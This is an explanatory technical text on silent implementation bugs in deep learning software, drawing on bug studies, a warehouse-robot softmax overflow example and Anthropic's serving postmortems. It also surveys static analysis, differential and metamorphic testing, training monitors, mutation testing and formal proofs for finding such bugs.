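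Other errors can be hidden by the calculation itself. A common choice for a neuron's function $\phi$ gives zero for every negative sum, so a bug that changes a sum from −3 to −1 has no effect on the output. Each neuron also contributes only a little to the final number. *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "coincidental correctness" for cases where a program runs faulty code but no failure follows. The study collected 175 bugs in programs that use TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks. Only 82 of them were certain to crash the program. A few of the others were found only when somebody read the code, after the network had already reached a satisfactory accuracy.

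Testing is harder too, because even a network produced by correct code misses some people, so one wrong output doesn't prove there is a bug. Programmers therefore look at average accuracy or loss, but nobody knows beforehand how well correct code would do. If the robot's network detects 97 percent of people, the team can't tell whether it would detect 99 percent without a bug. Training also involves random choices, so two runs of the same program give different networks.

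Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, planted seven kinds of faults in 38 programs and used a statistical test to decide which ones had changed the results. Faults in how a program sets the starting weights never made a detectable difference. Some of these changes may have replaced one reasonable method with another, so perhaps not all of them should count as faults. Of the 5,542 training runs from the other six kinds, only 562 (about 10 percent) crashed before completing one pass through the data.

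### What the bug studies counted

Zhang and colleagues took their 175 bugs from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help, and from GitHub, where they share code. The largest group, 44 bugs, arose because new versions of TensorFlow no longer worked with old programs, and all 44 caused error messages. Another 38 were mistakes in the structure or settings of the network. Four of those caused an error message. Most of the rest led to poor accuracy or other unexpected output, or had no known symptom.

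*A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to five libraries and listed 970 bugs, 415 from Stack Overflow and 555 from GitHub. Some later papers, including *TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026), give a total of 447, which doesn't match the original counts. About 32 percent of the bugs arose in data preparation, 27 percent in training and 23 percent in the choice of model. On average, more than 66 percent crashed the program.

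That share is probably too high for bugs in general, because people are more likely to ask for help when a program stops than when it is slightly inaccurate. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*. They found 149 relevant faults in 1,059 online discussions and code changes, and another 226 by interviewing 20 researchers and developers. Arrays of the wrong shape, which usually cause a crash, came up 21 times in the written material and 5 times in the interviews. A network with too many or too few layers came up once in the written material and 15 times in the interviews, and wrong training labels came up once and 12 times respectively. Even the interviews could cover only faults that somebody had eventually noticed.

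Humbatova and colleagues sorted the 375 faults into 92 specific types under five headings. They count any human mistake in development or training as a fault, so the list includes poor data as well as faulty code.

| Heading | What it covers | Possible example from the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The type of network, its layers and their functions | The last layer lacks the function that turns a score into a number between 0 and 1 |
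| Tensors and inputs | Arrays of numbers with the wrong shape, type or format | Each image arrives with its height and width exchanged |
| Training | Data quality and preparation, loss function, optimiser, settings and testing | The program rescales brightness in the training images but not in the test images |
| GPU usage | The graphics processors that do the arithmetic | Two processes overwrite each other's data |
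| API | Calls to the functions of a library | A programmer omits the call that switches the network from training to normal use |

A survey of 21 other developers supported the taxonomy. For each of 13 of the 15 fault groups in the survey, at least half of the developers had encountered such faults. Researchers still use the taxonomy, for example in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), which compares artificial faults with real ones.

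These studies covered programs that use a library. A bug in the library itself can affect every program built on it. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,000 such bugs in four libraries, including TensorFlow and its main rival, PyTorch. Researchers have since turned to the software that trains and runs large language models.

### From loading images to adjusting weights

Many silent bugs in data preparation involve image formats. One developer interviewed by Humbatova and colleagues had loaded images with the colour channels first instead of last. The program should have failed, but "that actually was a silent bug and it was running".

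Islam and colleagues describe a programmer who converted brightness values between 0 and 1 to whole numbers. Every value below 1 became 0, and the picture turned black. The programmer noticed at once because the image was being displayed. If the robot's training program did the same, the network would get images that were almost entirely black. People are near in 2 percent of them, so the network would minimize its loss by outputting 0.02 every time. It would then have an accuracy of 98 percent and a loss of about 0.1, but the robot would never stop for anyone.

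Accuracy that stays at the share of the most common class is therefore a warning sign, but the bug may be in the code that measures accuracy. Zhang and colleagues discuss a network whose accuracy never rose above 69 percent on data in which about 69 percent of the answers were zero. Its programmer tried other optimisers, loss functions and batch sizes without success. The bug was in the line that counted correct answers, which used raw scores instead of probabilities.

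A programmer defining a model can easily confuse building the network with running it. Another user in the same collection wanted a network to apply one set of averages during training and a different set afterwards. The program chose between them with an ordinary "if" statement, which ran only once, when TensorFlow built the network. The user found the bug by plotting the averages and seeing that they never changed.

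Running steps in the wrong order can also cause bugs. One program for predicting video loaded weights from earlier training, then overwrote them all with random numbers. A user reported heavily blurred pictures and a poor loss value. If the program had then trained the network further, that training might have repaired much of the damage, and the error would have been harder to notice.

It is often unclear whether a bad choice of loss function or optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is a bug. One developer told Humbatova and colleagues that changing the size of the training steps by a factor of 10 or 100 could alter accuracy by 10 to 15 percent. Nobody knows the best value beforehand, so a poor one may be an unlucky guess. But if the robot's design document specifies that missed people count ten times and the program counts them once, that is plainly an implementation bug. The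 network still trains, and its average loss may even be lower, because the program doesn't multiply the worst mistakes by ten.

### Training on many machines

The robot's network is small enough to train on one machine, but large language models need hundreds or thousands of processors. In a simple arrangement, each of eight machines has a copy of the network and calculates $\partial L/\partial w$ for its own share of the examples. The machines then average their results and all take the same step. Bugs in this process may not stop training. If a programmer adds the eight results instead of averaging them, every step is eight times too large. If all the machines choose their examples with the same random seed, they may process identical examples, so seven of them do no useful work.

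Bug reports contain few clear examples of this kind. In *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025) sorted 849 user-reported problems with DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, three libraries for training on many processors, and identified 34 symptoms and 28 causes. The most common symptoms specific to distributed systems were set-up failures, memory problems and unexpected performance. Users could solve 37 percent of the problems by correcting versions and dependencies, and another 32 percent by adjusting how they used the library's distributed features.

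Ma and colleagues left out problems that developers had fixed in the libraries' own code, so their figures mostly reflect how hard the libraries are to set up. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) covers the kind of problem they left out, with 308 resolved bugs from the same three libraries.

### Conversion, compilers and runtimes

After training, engineers convert the weights to a smaller format, and a compiler may translate the network into instructions for a particular chip. The network can't compensate for bugs introduced at this stage, because its weights are fixed, but the bugs can still be hard to notice. Suppose the conversion program doubles the robot's final score, which a standard function then turns into a number between 0 and 1. The robot stops if that number is above 0.5, which happens whenever the score is positive. Doubling the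 score doesn't change its sign, so the robot makes the same decisions as before and every test passes. Later, the team lowers the threshold to 0.35 to catch more half-hidden people. An image with a score of −0.5 should now give 0.38 and stop the robot, but the doubled score of −1 gives 0.27, so the robot keeps driving.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, studied 929 bugs in five inference engines, the software that runs large language models. They found 132 bugs in model conversion. Most of these stopped the conversion, but 22 produced incorrect files, and in 8 of those the file looked complete and no warning appeared. One engine accepted a broken model file and wrote a new file from it without reporting a problem. In another case, a user converted a model to 8-bit numbers and ran it on an engine set up for a 16-bit format, and the model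 produced the wrong words.

Of the 929 bugs, 71 percent appeared while the engine was running a model. Liu and colleagues looked for signs that could reveal a wrong output even though a language model has no single right answer. Among 102 bugs that affected the text, 37 produced garbled characters, 20 meaningless sentences, 15 answers of abnormal length and 13 repetitions of the same string. The remaining 17 produced different text under different software or optimisation methods, even with all randomness switched off. One of these came from a mistake in the code that gives the model each word's position.

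Over all phases, about 65 percent of the bugs caused crashes, and only 12 bugs were silent errors. This is weak evidence that silent errors are rare, because the researchers could count only bugs that somebody had noticed and reported. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) describes a separate analysis of two popular packages for running language models, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM. About 40 percent of the bugs in that analysis came from incorrect use of programming interfaces, and the existing tests had missed most of the bugs.

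### A person the robot detects too well

A short calculation shows how a runtime bug can turn a correct detection into a failure. Suppose the last layer of the robot's network computes two scores, $z_1$ for "person" and $z_2$ for "empty". A function called softmax combines them into the single number that the network outputs:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}$$

The robot stops if $p > 0.5$. Its computer uses 32-bit numbers, the largest of which is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. It can store $e^{88}$, which is about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, but $e^{89}$ is about $4.5 \times 10^{38}$, so the computer replaces it with infinity.

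Now someone in bright clothing steps directly in front of the robot, and the network computes $z_1 = 89$ and $z_2 = 80$. The numerator is infinite, and so is the denominator, which is infinity plus $5.5 \times 10^{34}$. Infinity divided by infinity has no definite value, so the result is "not a number", or NaN. Under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, the test "NaN is greater than 0.5" is false, so the code doesn't apply the brake.

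| $z_1$ (person) | $z_2$ (empty) | Correct $p$ | Computed $p$ | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 80 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | Stops |
| 89 | 80 | 0.9999 | NaN | Drives on |
| 80 | 89 | 0.0001 | 0 | Drives on, correctly |

The bottom row shows why tests could easily miss the bug. If only the score for "empty" is too large, the computer divides an ordinary number by infinity and gets 0, which leads to the right decision. Images of empty aisles would therefore not reveal the bug, however many were tested. Images of people who are hard to make out would not reveal it either, because their scores are lower and the robot fails only for people whom the network detects with the greatest confidence.

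The repair is to subtract the larger score, $m = \max(z_1, z_2)$, from both scores first:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_1-m}}{e^{z_1-m}+e^{z_2-m}}$$

This multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^{-m}$, so the fraction keeps its value. The larger exponent is now 0, and $e^0 = 1$. The other term lies between 0 and 1, so the denominator lies between 1 and 2 and can't be infinite or zero. For scores of 89 and 80, the computer gets $1/(1+e^{-9})$, or 0.9999, and the robot stops.

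Standard libraries already do this subtraction. The bug is more likely when a programmer rewrites softmax for the robot's small computer, and the network would then still pass every test on the machines that trained it. Converting the network to a 16-bit format can also make overflow much more frequent. The largest number in one common 16-bit format is 65,504, which lowers the limit for a score from about 88.7 to about 11.1.

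The subtraction works only if the scores are finite, so the programmer should also change the test. "Stop if $p$ is greater than 0.5" and "drive on only if $p$ is at most 0.5" give the same result for every ordinary number. If $p$ is NaN, both comparisons are false, so the robot stops only under the second rule.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar bug in a published TensorFlow tutorial. The loss function multiplied a label by the logarithm of an output. When the label was 0 and the output came close enough to 0, the program computed $0 \times \ln 0$, which is also NaN. The tutorial worked on its original data, but on other data it crashed after about 8,000 training steps. Because of the random choices in training, one run might fail at step 7,900 and the next at 8,100, so someone who stopped at 8,000 could miss the bug. Adding a tiny constant to the output before taking the logarithm prevented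 the crash.

A reviewer could find the softmax fault without the robot's requirements. Softmax should always give a number between 0 and 1, whatever the product is for, but the code gives NaN for some finite scores. The fault is therefore intrinsic even on the narrow reading, which excludes most faults in a learned function. To find out whether it can cause a failure, the reviewer also needs the weights and the range of pixel values, because these determine whether any image can produce a score of 89. The reviewer needs the three-metre rule only to decide that driving on is the dangerous response. In a machine that sorts apples, the same fault might send a good apple to the wrong bin.

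### Serving bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Bugs of this kind also reach products that millions of people use. In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude language models began getting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the problem to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models.

One bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server,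 so some people were affected much more than others. Engineers released a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on the company's own platform by 16 September.

The next bug was a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, and it lasted from 25 August to 2 September. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so a person who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer. Anthropic does not say what share of requests the bug affected.

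The remaining bug was in the compiler for the same chips. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software then picks one of the likelier words. Engineers had already noticed in December 2024 that the software sometimes dropped the most probable word. The model computed its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler carried out some later operations with 32 bits. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the 16-bit format can represent only numbers about 0.002 apart, so probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4005 become equal, while with 32 bits they remain different. Two operations could therefore identify different words as the most probable.

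The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed a different bug that the workaround had been hiding. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable words sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The results also depended on which operations had run before and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September, then switched to an exact method.

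Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and had first tried them on small groups of users. It says these checks failed because the models often recover from an isolated mistake, the symptoms differed between types of hardware, privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and it relied too much on noisy evaluations. As a rough example, suppose a model normally solves 80 percent of a set of tasks, but only 60 percent when a request goes to the wrong server. If this happens to 0.8 percent of requests, the average falls by 0.16 percentage points, while the result of a 1,000-task test varies by about 1.3 points through chance. Even if 16 percent of requests went to the wrong server, the average would fall by only 3.2 points.

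### A caching bug in 2026

A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again names three causes, but only one was clearly an implementation bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier changes. To save time and money, engineers set the program to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A mistake in the code made the program delete it again at every later step of that session. The model became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices.

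The bug was live from 26 March to 10 April. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests it affected. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, as well as tests of single components and of the whole product. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause after they started looking for it.

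The other two causes were deliberate changes that turned out badly. From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code set the model's reasoning effort lower by default. From 16 to 20 April, it instructed the model to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3 percent. In both cases the code did what its programmers intended, so these were mistakes in the specification. Users couldn't tell these mistakes from bugs in the code. Fortune (2026) reports that several cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering work.

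The model's weights and the software that ran them did not change. Testing the network alone would not have revealed the bug, which was in the code that selected what to send to it. The warehouse robot also has such code. If its camera process delivered an hour-old image whenever the robot had stood still for an hour, a faultless network would correctly classify the aisle in that image as empty, even though the aisle might no longer be empty.

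## Finding implementation bugs by analysis, testing and proof

To find a bug, a programmer needs something to compare the code's output with. For most software that is the right answer, which somebody can work out by hand for a few test cases. Nobody can do this for the third layer of a neural network, because it may take millions of multiplications for a single photograph. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes a similar problem in the libraries that neural networks are built on. Silent bugs have no universal criterion of correctness, because the right result depends on the function, the input and the context.

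Engineers therefore use substitutes for the right answer, such as general rules of computing, a second implementation, or the same program's output on a related input. The substitute they choose largely determines which bugs they can find.

### Static analysis

Static analysis examines a program without running it. It checks the code against rules that every program should obey whatever its purpose, such as never dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array.

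Abstract interpretation, a form of static analysis, works with ranges instead of single values. The warehouse robot's faulty softmax function gives NaN when the score for "person" reaches 89. If both scores can lie anywhere between −120 and 120, then $e^{z_1}$ can be as large as $e^{120}$, which overflows, so the analyser reports a possible NaN without needing an image of a person in bright clothing to trigger it.

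The repaired function subtracts the larger score $m$ first. An analyser that tracks only ranges will report an error here too. Since $z_1$ and $m$ both lie between −120 and 120, it calculates that $z_1 - m$ could be 240. To avoid this false alarm, it has to record that $z_1$ never exceeds $m$. It also has to record that one of the two differences is exactly 0. Otherwise it can't rule out both exponentials rounding to zero, which would make the denominator zero. Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, mention a tool called DEBAR that tracks relations between variables as well as ranges.

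Under the definition IEC uses, abstract interpretation is sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. If a sound analyser raises no alarm about the softmax function, no pair of scores in the assumed range can produce NaN. An alarm may be false, however. Other static tools search for known bad patterns. NeuraLint, for example, turns a network's program into a graph and applies 23 rules to it. A program that passes may still have a fault that none of the rules describes.

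Shape checkers compare the sizes of arrays. They can find a layer with 512 outputs in front of one that takes 256 inputs, but not a wrong array of the right size. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that transposed some of the weight matrices when it loaded OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-20b for further training. The matrices were square, so their shapes were still correct. Training started with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell, and the run passed the team's checks for stable training.

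Simple facts about a program's structure are also of little use for predicting whether it will train well. Jahan, Shah and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as the number of layers and neurons. It distinguished faulty programs from correct ones with 62.5 percent accuracy, but about 63 percent of the programs in the test set were faulty, so labelling every program faulty would have been about as accurate.

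### Differential testing

In differential testing, engineers compare two programs that should do the same calculation. The robot's team could run 10,000 images through the original network on the training machines and through the converted network on the robot's computer. They should compare the scores, not just the decisions, so that the conversion bug that doubles every score shows up on the first image.

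Two correct programs for the same calculation rarely agree to the last digit, because computers round after each step and the programs add numbers in different orders. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Testers therefore need a tolerance when they compare outputs, and they will miss a bug whose effect is smaller than that tolerance.

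Wen and colleagues, who work at Amazon, base their tolerance on measurements. They run one training step with the software under test and the same step with a separate implementation on an ordinary processor. For each group of layers, they compare the two sets of gradients, the derivatives $\partial L/\partial w$ that determine how training adjusts the weights:

$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

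They also measure how large $s$ gets without any bug, both between two runs of the same program ($F_1$) and between 16-bit and 32-bit runs of the reference ($F_2$). A group of layers fails if $s$ is more than four times the larger of these. In tests on three models, steps without a known defect reached at most 3.44 times this noise level, and the defective steps that failed reached at least 4.35 times. The gap is narrow, and the 4.35 figure excludes any defect too small to fail the test.

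In September and October 2026, the team used this and similar comparisons on five language models and three training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. They first found 29 of the 32 by comparing one part of training with a trusted reference. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the whole-run checks. In one case, the software left the end-of-reply marker out of the loss, so the model was never trained to stop.

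The two programs have to be independent. Wen and colleagues cite a result in which comparing outputs from ordinary processors and graphics processors missed 30 of 31 silent bugs that another method had found. Presumably the two versions shared most of their code, so a mistake in the shared part produced the same wrong result in both. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the five models, had no suitable separate implementation yet, and the team gave no verdict on its layers.

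Compilers need this kind of test as much as libraries do, but *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) notes that researchers have mainly studied bugs in libraries and in users' own code.

The robot's 8-bit conversion makes a tolerance particularly hard to choose. If 256 values cover the range from −1 to 1, they are about 0.008 apart, and correct rounding can move a weight by up to about 0.004. Nobody knows beforehand how far thousands of such changes will shift a score. It is better to compare the robot's results with those of a second program that does the same 8-bit arithmetic on a desktop computer. Whole-number results should match exactly, so that part of the calculation needs no tolerance.

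### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs with each other. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, even if nobody knows what either output should be. For softmax, adding the same constant $c$ to both scores should change nothing:

$$\frac{e^{z_1+c}}{e^{z_1+c}+e^{z_2+c}} = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the robot's faulty function gives 0.731. If the tester adds 100 to both scores, it gives NaN, which reveals the bug even if the tester doesn't know that 0.731 was right. Adding 50 would not have revealed it, because $e^{52}$ still fits into a 32-bit floating-point number. A function that swapped "person" and "empty" would pass the test with every constant, because adding a constant to both scores leaves $1-p$ unchanged, just as it does $p$.

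*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) used a relation of this kind to find a bug in timm, a widely used collection of image networks. No image in a batch should affect the result for another. The test replaces the first image in a batch with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for all the others stay the same. The GCViT network failed. Its scores for an image changed by up to 0.01 depending on which other images were in the batch, compared with an average score size of only 0.21.

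GCViT cuts each image into windows and combines each window with information about the whole image. For two images, A and B, with two windows each, the windows come in the order A, A, B, B. The code supplied the whole-image information in the order A, B, A, B, so the second window of A received information about B. Replacing one function call fixed this. Gwardys points out that nobody could have spotted the bug from the loss or the accuracy. If the robot's team trained such a network in batches and then ran it on one image at a time, the weights would have adapted to a mixture of information from different images that never occurs on the robot.

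Some metamorphic relations test a network's weights more than its code. For example, a mirrored photograph of a person still shows a person, but the network's decision may change even if the programmers made no mistake.

### Rules for a training run

Other tools check rules while a network trains. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019) observed in *TFCheck* that methods for testing finished networks assume the training program has no bugs, and they collected routines for checking that assumption. Monitors of this type look for problems such as weights that never change, gradients that vanish or a loss that becomes NaN. People wrote these rules by hand, and a rule about the loss has to allow for much normal variation.

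*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, which derives its rules from training runs that work. It records which library functions an example program calls and how the weights change. It then generates candidate rules from templates (for instance, that two arrays stay equal), discards those that the records contradict, and works out when the others hold. It reports any violation in a new run.

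Jiang and colleagues developed the idea from a bug in the 2022 training of BLOOM-176B, a large language model. The training ran on 384 graphics processors, several of which held identical copies of certain small layers. The software should have limited the size of these layers' gradients on every processor, but it did so only on the first, and the copies gradually diverged. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed the problem for ten days. In a small reproduction, TrainCheck reported it in the third training step, one step after the faulty code first ran. TrainCheck required the copies to be identical, so even a difference of $10^{-8}$ was enough to trigger the report.

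The team reproduced 20 real silent errors to compare methods. TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that watch signals such as loss and accuracy found two in total, both cases in which the network had stopped learning. Shape checkers found one. TrainCheck missed a wrong calculation of the total number of training steps and a bug in saving the weights, because it doesn't track the variables involved. It also helped uncover six previously unknown bugs. In their March 2026 talk *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang said that people who train models still relied on coarse and noisy signals.

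TrainCheck learns its rules from runs of example programs. If those programs share a mistake with the program under test, the mistake may become a rule. The examples also can't supply rules for requirements specific to one product. No tutorial multiplies the loss for missed people by ten, so TrainCheck would not report an error if the robot's programmer forgot to do so. A reviewer would find that bug by checking the code against the design document.

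### Automatic diagnosis

A failed check does not always reveal the cause, so researchers have trained classifiers to identify the fault from measurements of a training run, such as its loss and gradients. In the system built by Jahan and colleagues, one classifier first predicts whether a program is faulty. If so, seven others each check for one category of fault, such as faults in the loss function or the layers, and further analysis narrows down the fault in two of the categories. The training data came from 14,652 variants of 60 real programs. About two thirds of the variants had planted faults that made them worse.

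Jahan examined such classifiers more critically on the 38 programs from the 2026 study. One test used new runs of programs that were also used in training, and the other used programs left out of training entirely.

| Classifier and task | Familiar programs | New programs |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical classifier from 2025, seven categories | 92% | 63% (52 real faulty programs) |
| Logistic regression, four fault types | 47% | 28% |
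| Random forests with the features of two earlier tools, four fault types | Over 65% | 32% |

Random guessing among four types would be right 25 percent of the time, so the last two results for new programs are barely useful. The first row comes from the 2025 study and isn't directly comparable, because there a program with several faults counts as a success if the classifier identifies one of them.

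Jahan traced the gap to the classifiers' ability to recognise programs. In 62 percent of cases, the same measurements were enough to identify which of the 38 programs had produced a run, compared with less than 3 percent by chance. Jahan then shuffled the fault labels within each program, which removed any link there between the measurements and the fault. With six fault types, a classifier still scored 41 percent on familiar programs, against 47 percent with the true labels. Most of its accuracy on those programs had therefore come from learning which faults were common in which program.

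Warnings of numerical trouble carried over better to new programs. On those programs, a classifier that also measured the curvature of the loss ranked a run with an exploding loss above a stable one about 98 percent of the time, after one pass through the data.

Language models have done better at naming faults. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with specialised tools on a mixture of planted and real faults, measuring recall, the share of the faults that a tool names. The specialised tools reached at most 0.31 when only the known fix counted as right, and at most 0.61 when other changes that worked as well were also accepted. GPT-4 averaged 0.91, but it returned a list of possible causes, which the researchers matched to fault types by hand, and a long list makes high recall easier to achieve. The study also found that trying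 random changes often repaired networks better than the most advanced repair tool from software engineering.

Systems newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, can investigate a fault as well as suggest one. In Amazon's tests in autumn 2026, a coding agent formed hypotheses, ran small experiments and found the cause of all 61 problems, tracing 50 of them to the code. A human reviewer approved its plans and confirmed each problem. The agent could choose which checks to run but could not set the rules for passing them.

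### Planted bugs and repeated training

When all tests pass, engineers still need to know whether the tests could have found a bug. In mutation testing, they deliberately add a bug to the program, creating a "mutant", and check whether the tests detect it. For ordinary software, one test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant is enough. For a neural network, two training runs of the same program also differ, so engineers have to compare a group of runs of the original with a group of runs of the mutant.

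Suppose the robot's team trains the original program five times, and the networks detect 96.8, 96.9, 97.0, 97.1 and 97.2 percent of people. Five runs of the mutant give 96.4, 96.5, 96.7, 96.9 and 97.0 percent. The averages are 97.0 and 96.7. A common statistical test divides the difference by its expected random variation, which it calculates from the variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ of the two groups and the number of runs $n$ in each:

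$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/n}} = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{(0.025+0.065)/5}} \approx 2.24$$

With five runs in each group, $t$ must exceed about 2.31 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The bug therefore counts as undetected, although on average it makes the robot miss 12 more people in every 4,000. If the team trained each version ten times and found the same averages and variances, $t$ would be about 3.16 and the limit about 2.10, so the bug would count as detected. A mutant may therefore go undetected because the change is harmless, the test set is weak or there were too few runs.

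The first widely known tool, DeepMutation (2018), planted faults in training data, training programs and trained weights. In 2021, Humbatova and colleagues introduced DeepCrime, which based its faults on studies of real ones. They proposed 35 kinds of change and implemented 24 that act before training, such as wrong labels, a lower learning rate or a missing activation function. DeepCrime requires the difference between the groups of runs to be both statistically significant and large enough, because with hundreds of runs even a trivial difference becomes significant.

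Planted bugs are useful only if they resemble real ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, from December 2025, compares them with 86 real faults. The researchers trained each version five times. For every test input, they counted how often the faulty version was wrong where the correct version was right. Here is an example with three images:

| Image | Share of runs in which it reveals the planted bug | Share of runs in which it reveals the real bug |
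|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 |

The researchers measure the overlap by dividing the sum of each row's smaller number by the sum of each row's larger number. Here the result is $0.8/(1.0+0.6+0.4)$, or 0.4. A value of 1 would mean both bugs show up on the same images equally often.

Bugs planted before training resembled the real faults more closely than changes to finished weights did, and had the highest typical overlap for 64 of the 86 faults. But the median overlap for the different kinds of planted bug was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Some of the mismatch is probably due to chance, because even two groups of five runs with the same bug would not fail on exactly the same images. A test set that reveals every planted bug could still miss many real ones. By one estimate in the study, planting bugs in finished weights takes about 150 times less time than retraining.

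The torchtest2 library runs 18 quick checks on a network and one batch of data, usually in about a second. It found 78 percent of the silent bugs that Gwardys planted in 191 networks of unfamiliar design, and it reported a failure on 11 of the 191 healthy networks. Gwardys also examined 28 reproduced problems from Stack Overflow. Only three were silent bugs that could show up in a network and a single batch, and the others included crashes and errors in data loading. The library could in principle detect only three of 18 silent errors from the TrainCheck collection. It found those that Gwardys was able to reproduce for it, but the 78 percent detection rate applies mainly to the bugs Gwardys chose to plant.

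### Proofs about code

A proof can cover every possible input, including those that no test has tried. In August 2024, IEC published TS 61508-3-2, a technical specification on using mathematics and logic to establish exact properties of software. According to its introduction, software can follow the methods recommended in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 and still fail while running, but the newer techniques can assure freedom from many types of such failures.

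The specification uses the term *assurance point* for a set of three things: two artefacts, each of them software or documentation, and a property of the pair that somebody could prove mathematically. The robot could have these three:

| First artefact | Second artefact | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety specification | Control code | The robot drives on only if the network's output is a number no greater than 0.5 |
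| Description of the layers | C code of the network | For all weights and all images, the code performs the calculation that the layers define |
| C code | Machine code | The machine code behaves as the C code prescribes |

The first proof would fail if someone had typed 0.95, and also if the code let the robot drive on after a NaN. The second is difficult for a general-purpose library, which may choose among many routines while it runs. Engineers can instead use a code generator, a program that writes plain C for one particular network. For a layer with 256 inputs and 64 outputs, the result might look like this:

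```c
/* layer 3: 256 inputs, 64 outputs */
for (int i = 0; i < 64; i++) {
    float sum = b3[i];
    for (int j = 0; j < 256; j++)
        sum += w3[i][j] * x[j];
    y[i] = sum < 0 ? 0 : sum;
}
```

A reviewer can trace each loop to a layer and each array to a matrix in the weight file. The loops run a fixed number of times, so a static analyser can check every array access and calculate a maximum running time. If the generator had written `w3[j][i]` by mistake, the code would read past the end of the array, and the analyser would report it. With 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the same mistake would stay inside the array, as it did in gpt-oss-20b, so this check would miss it. Trying to prove that the loops match the layer's definition would expose the mistake in both cases. The proof is about the generated code, so it does not depend on trusting the generator.

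For the third property, engineers can use a verified compiler. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a computer-checked proof that compilation preserves the program's behaviour. It produces code for ordinary processors but not graphics processors, so it suits a small network on a robot better than a large language model.

IEC's definition of an assurance point includes a warning that a proof may be possible in principle but too complex for an assessor to check reliably. A proof also has to describe the computer's arithmetic accurately. In exact arithmetic, the faulty softmax function is correct for all scores, so a proof that ignored overflow would miss the bug. The repaired function works even in extreme cases. If the scores are $-3 \times 10^{38}$ and $3 \times 10^{38}$, the subtraction overflows to minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, so the function returns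 a valid 0.

### Proofs about distributed training

Researchers have also applied proof to programs that divide the training of one network among many processors. Suppose two processors share a multiplication of a matrix $W$ by inputs $x$. Each takes half of the columns and the matching half of the inputs:

$$Wx = W_1x_1 + W_2x_2$$

The two processors then have to add their results. If a programmer averages them instead, the result is half what it should be. Algebra shows this for all possible weights and inputs, and a tool can carry out the same reasoning for a long chain of operations.

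According to Wen and colleagues, the tool TrainVerify proves that a plan for dividing a calculation among many processors is equivalent to doing the calculation on one, and the tool Entangle verifies a similar relation. Zulkifli's presentation slides, *TrainVerify*, report tests with plans for up to 8,192 graphics processors. TrainVerify shrinks the arrays to keep the proofs manageable, which is valid only on the assumption that the network's operations are linear. It also needs the plan as a graph.

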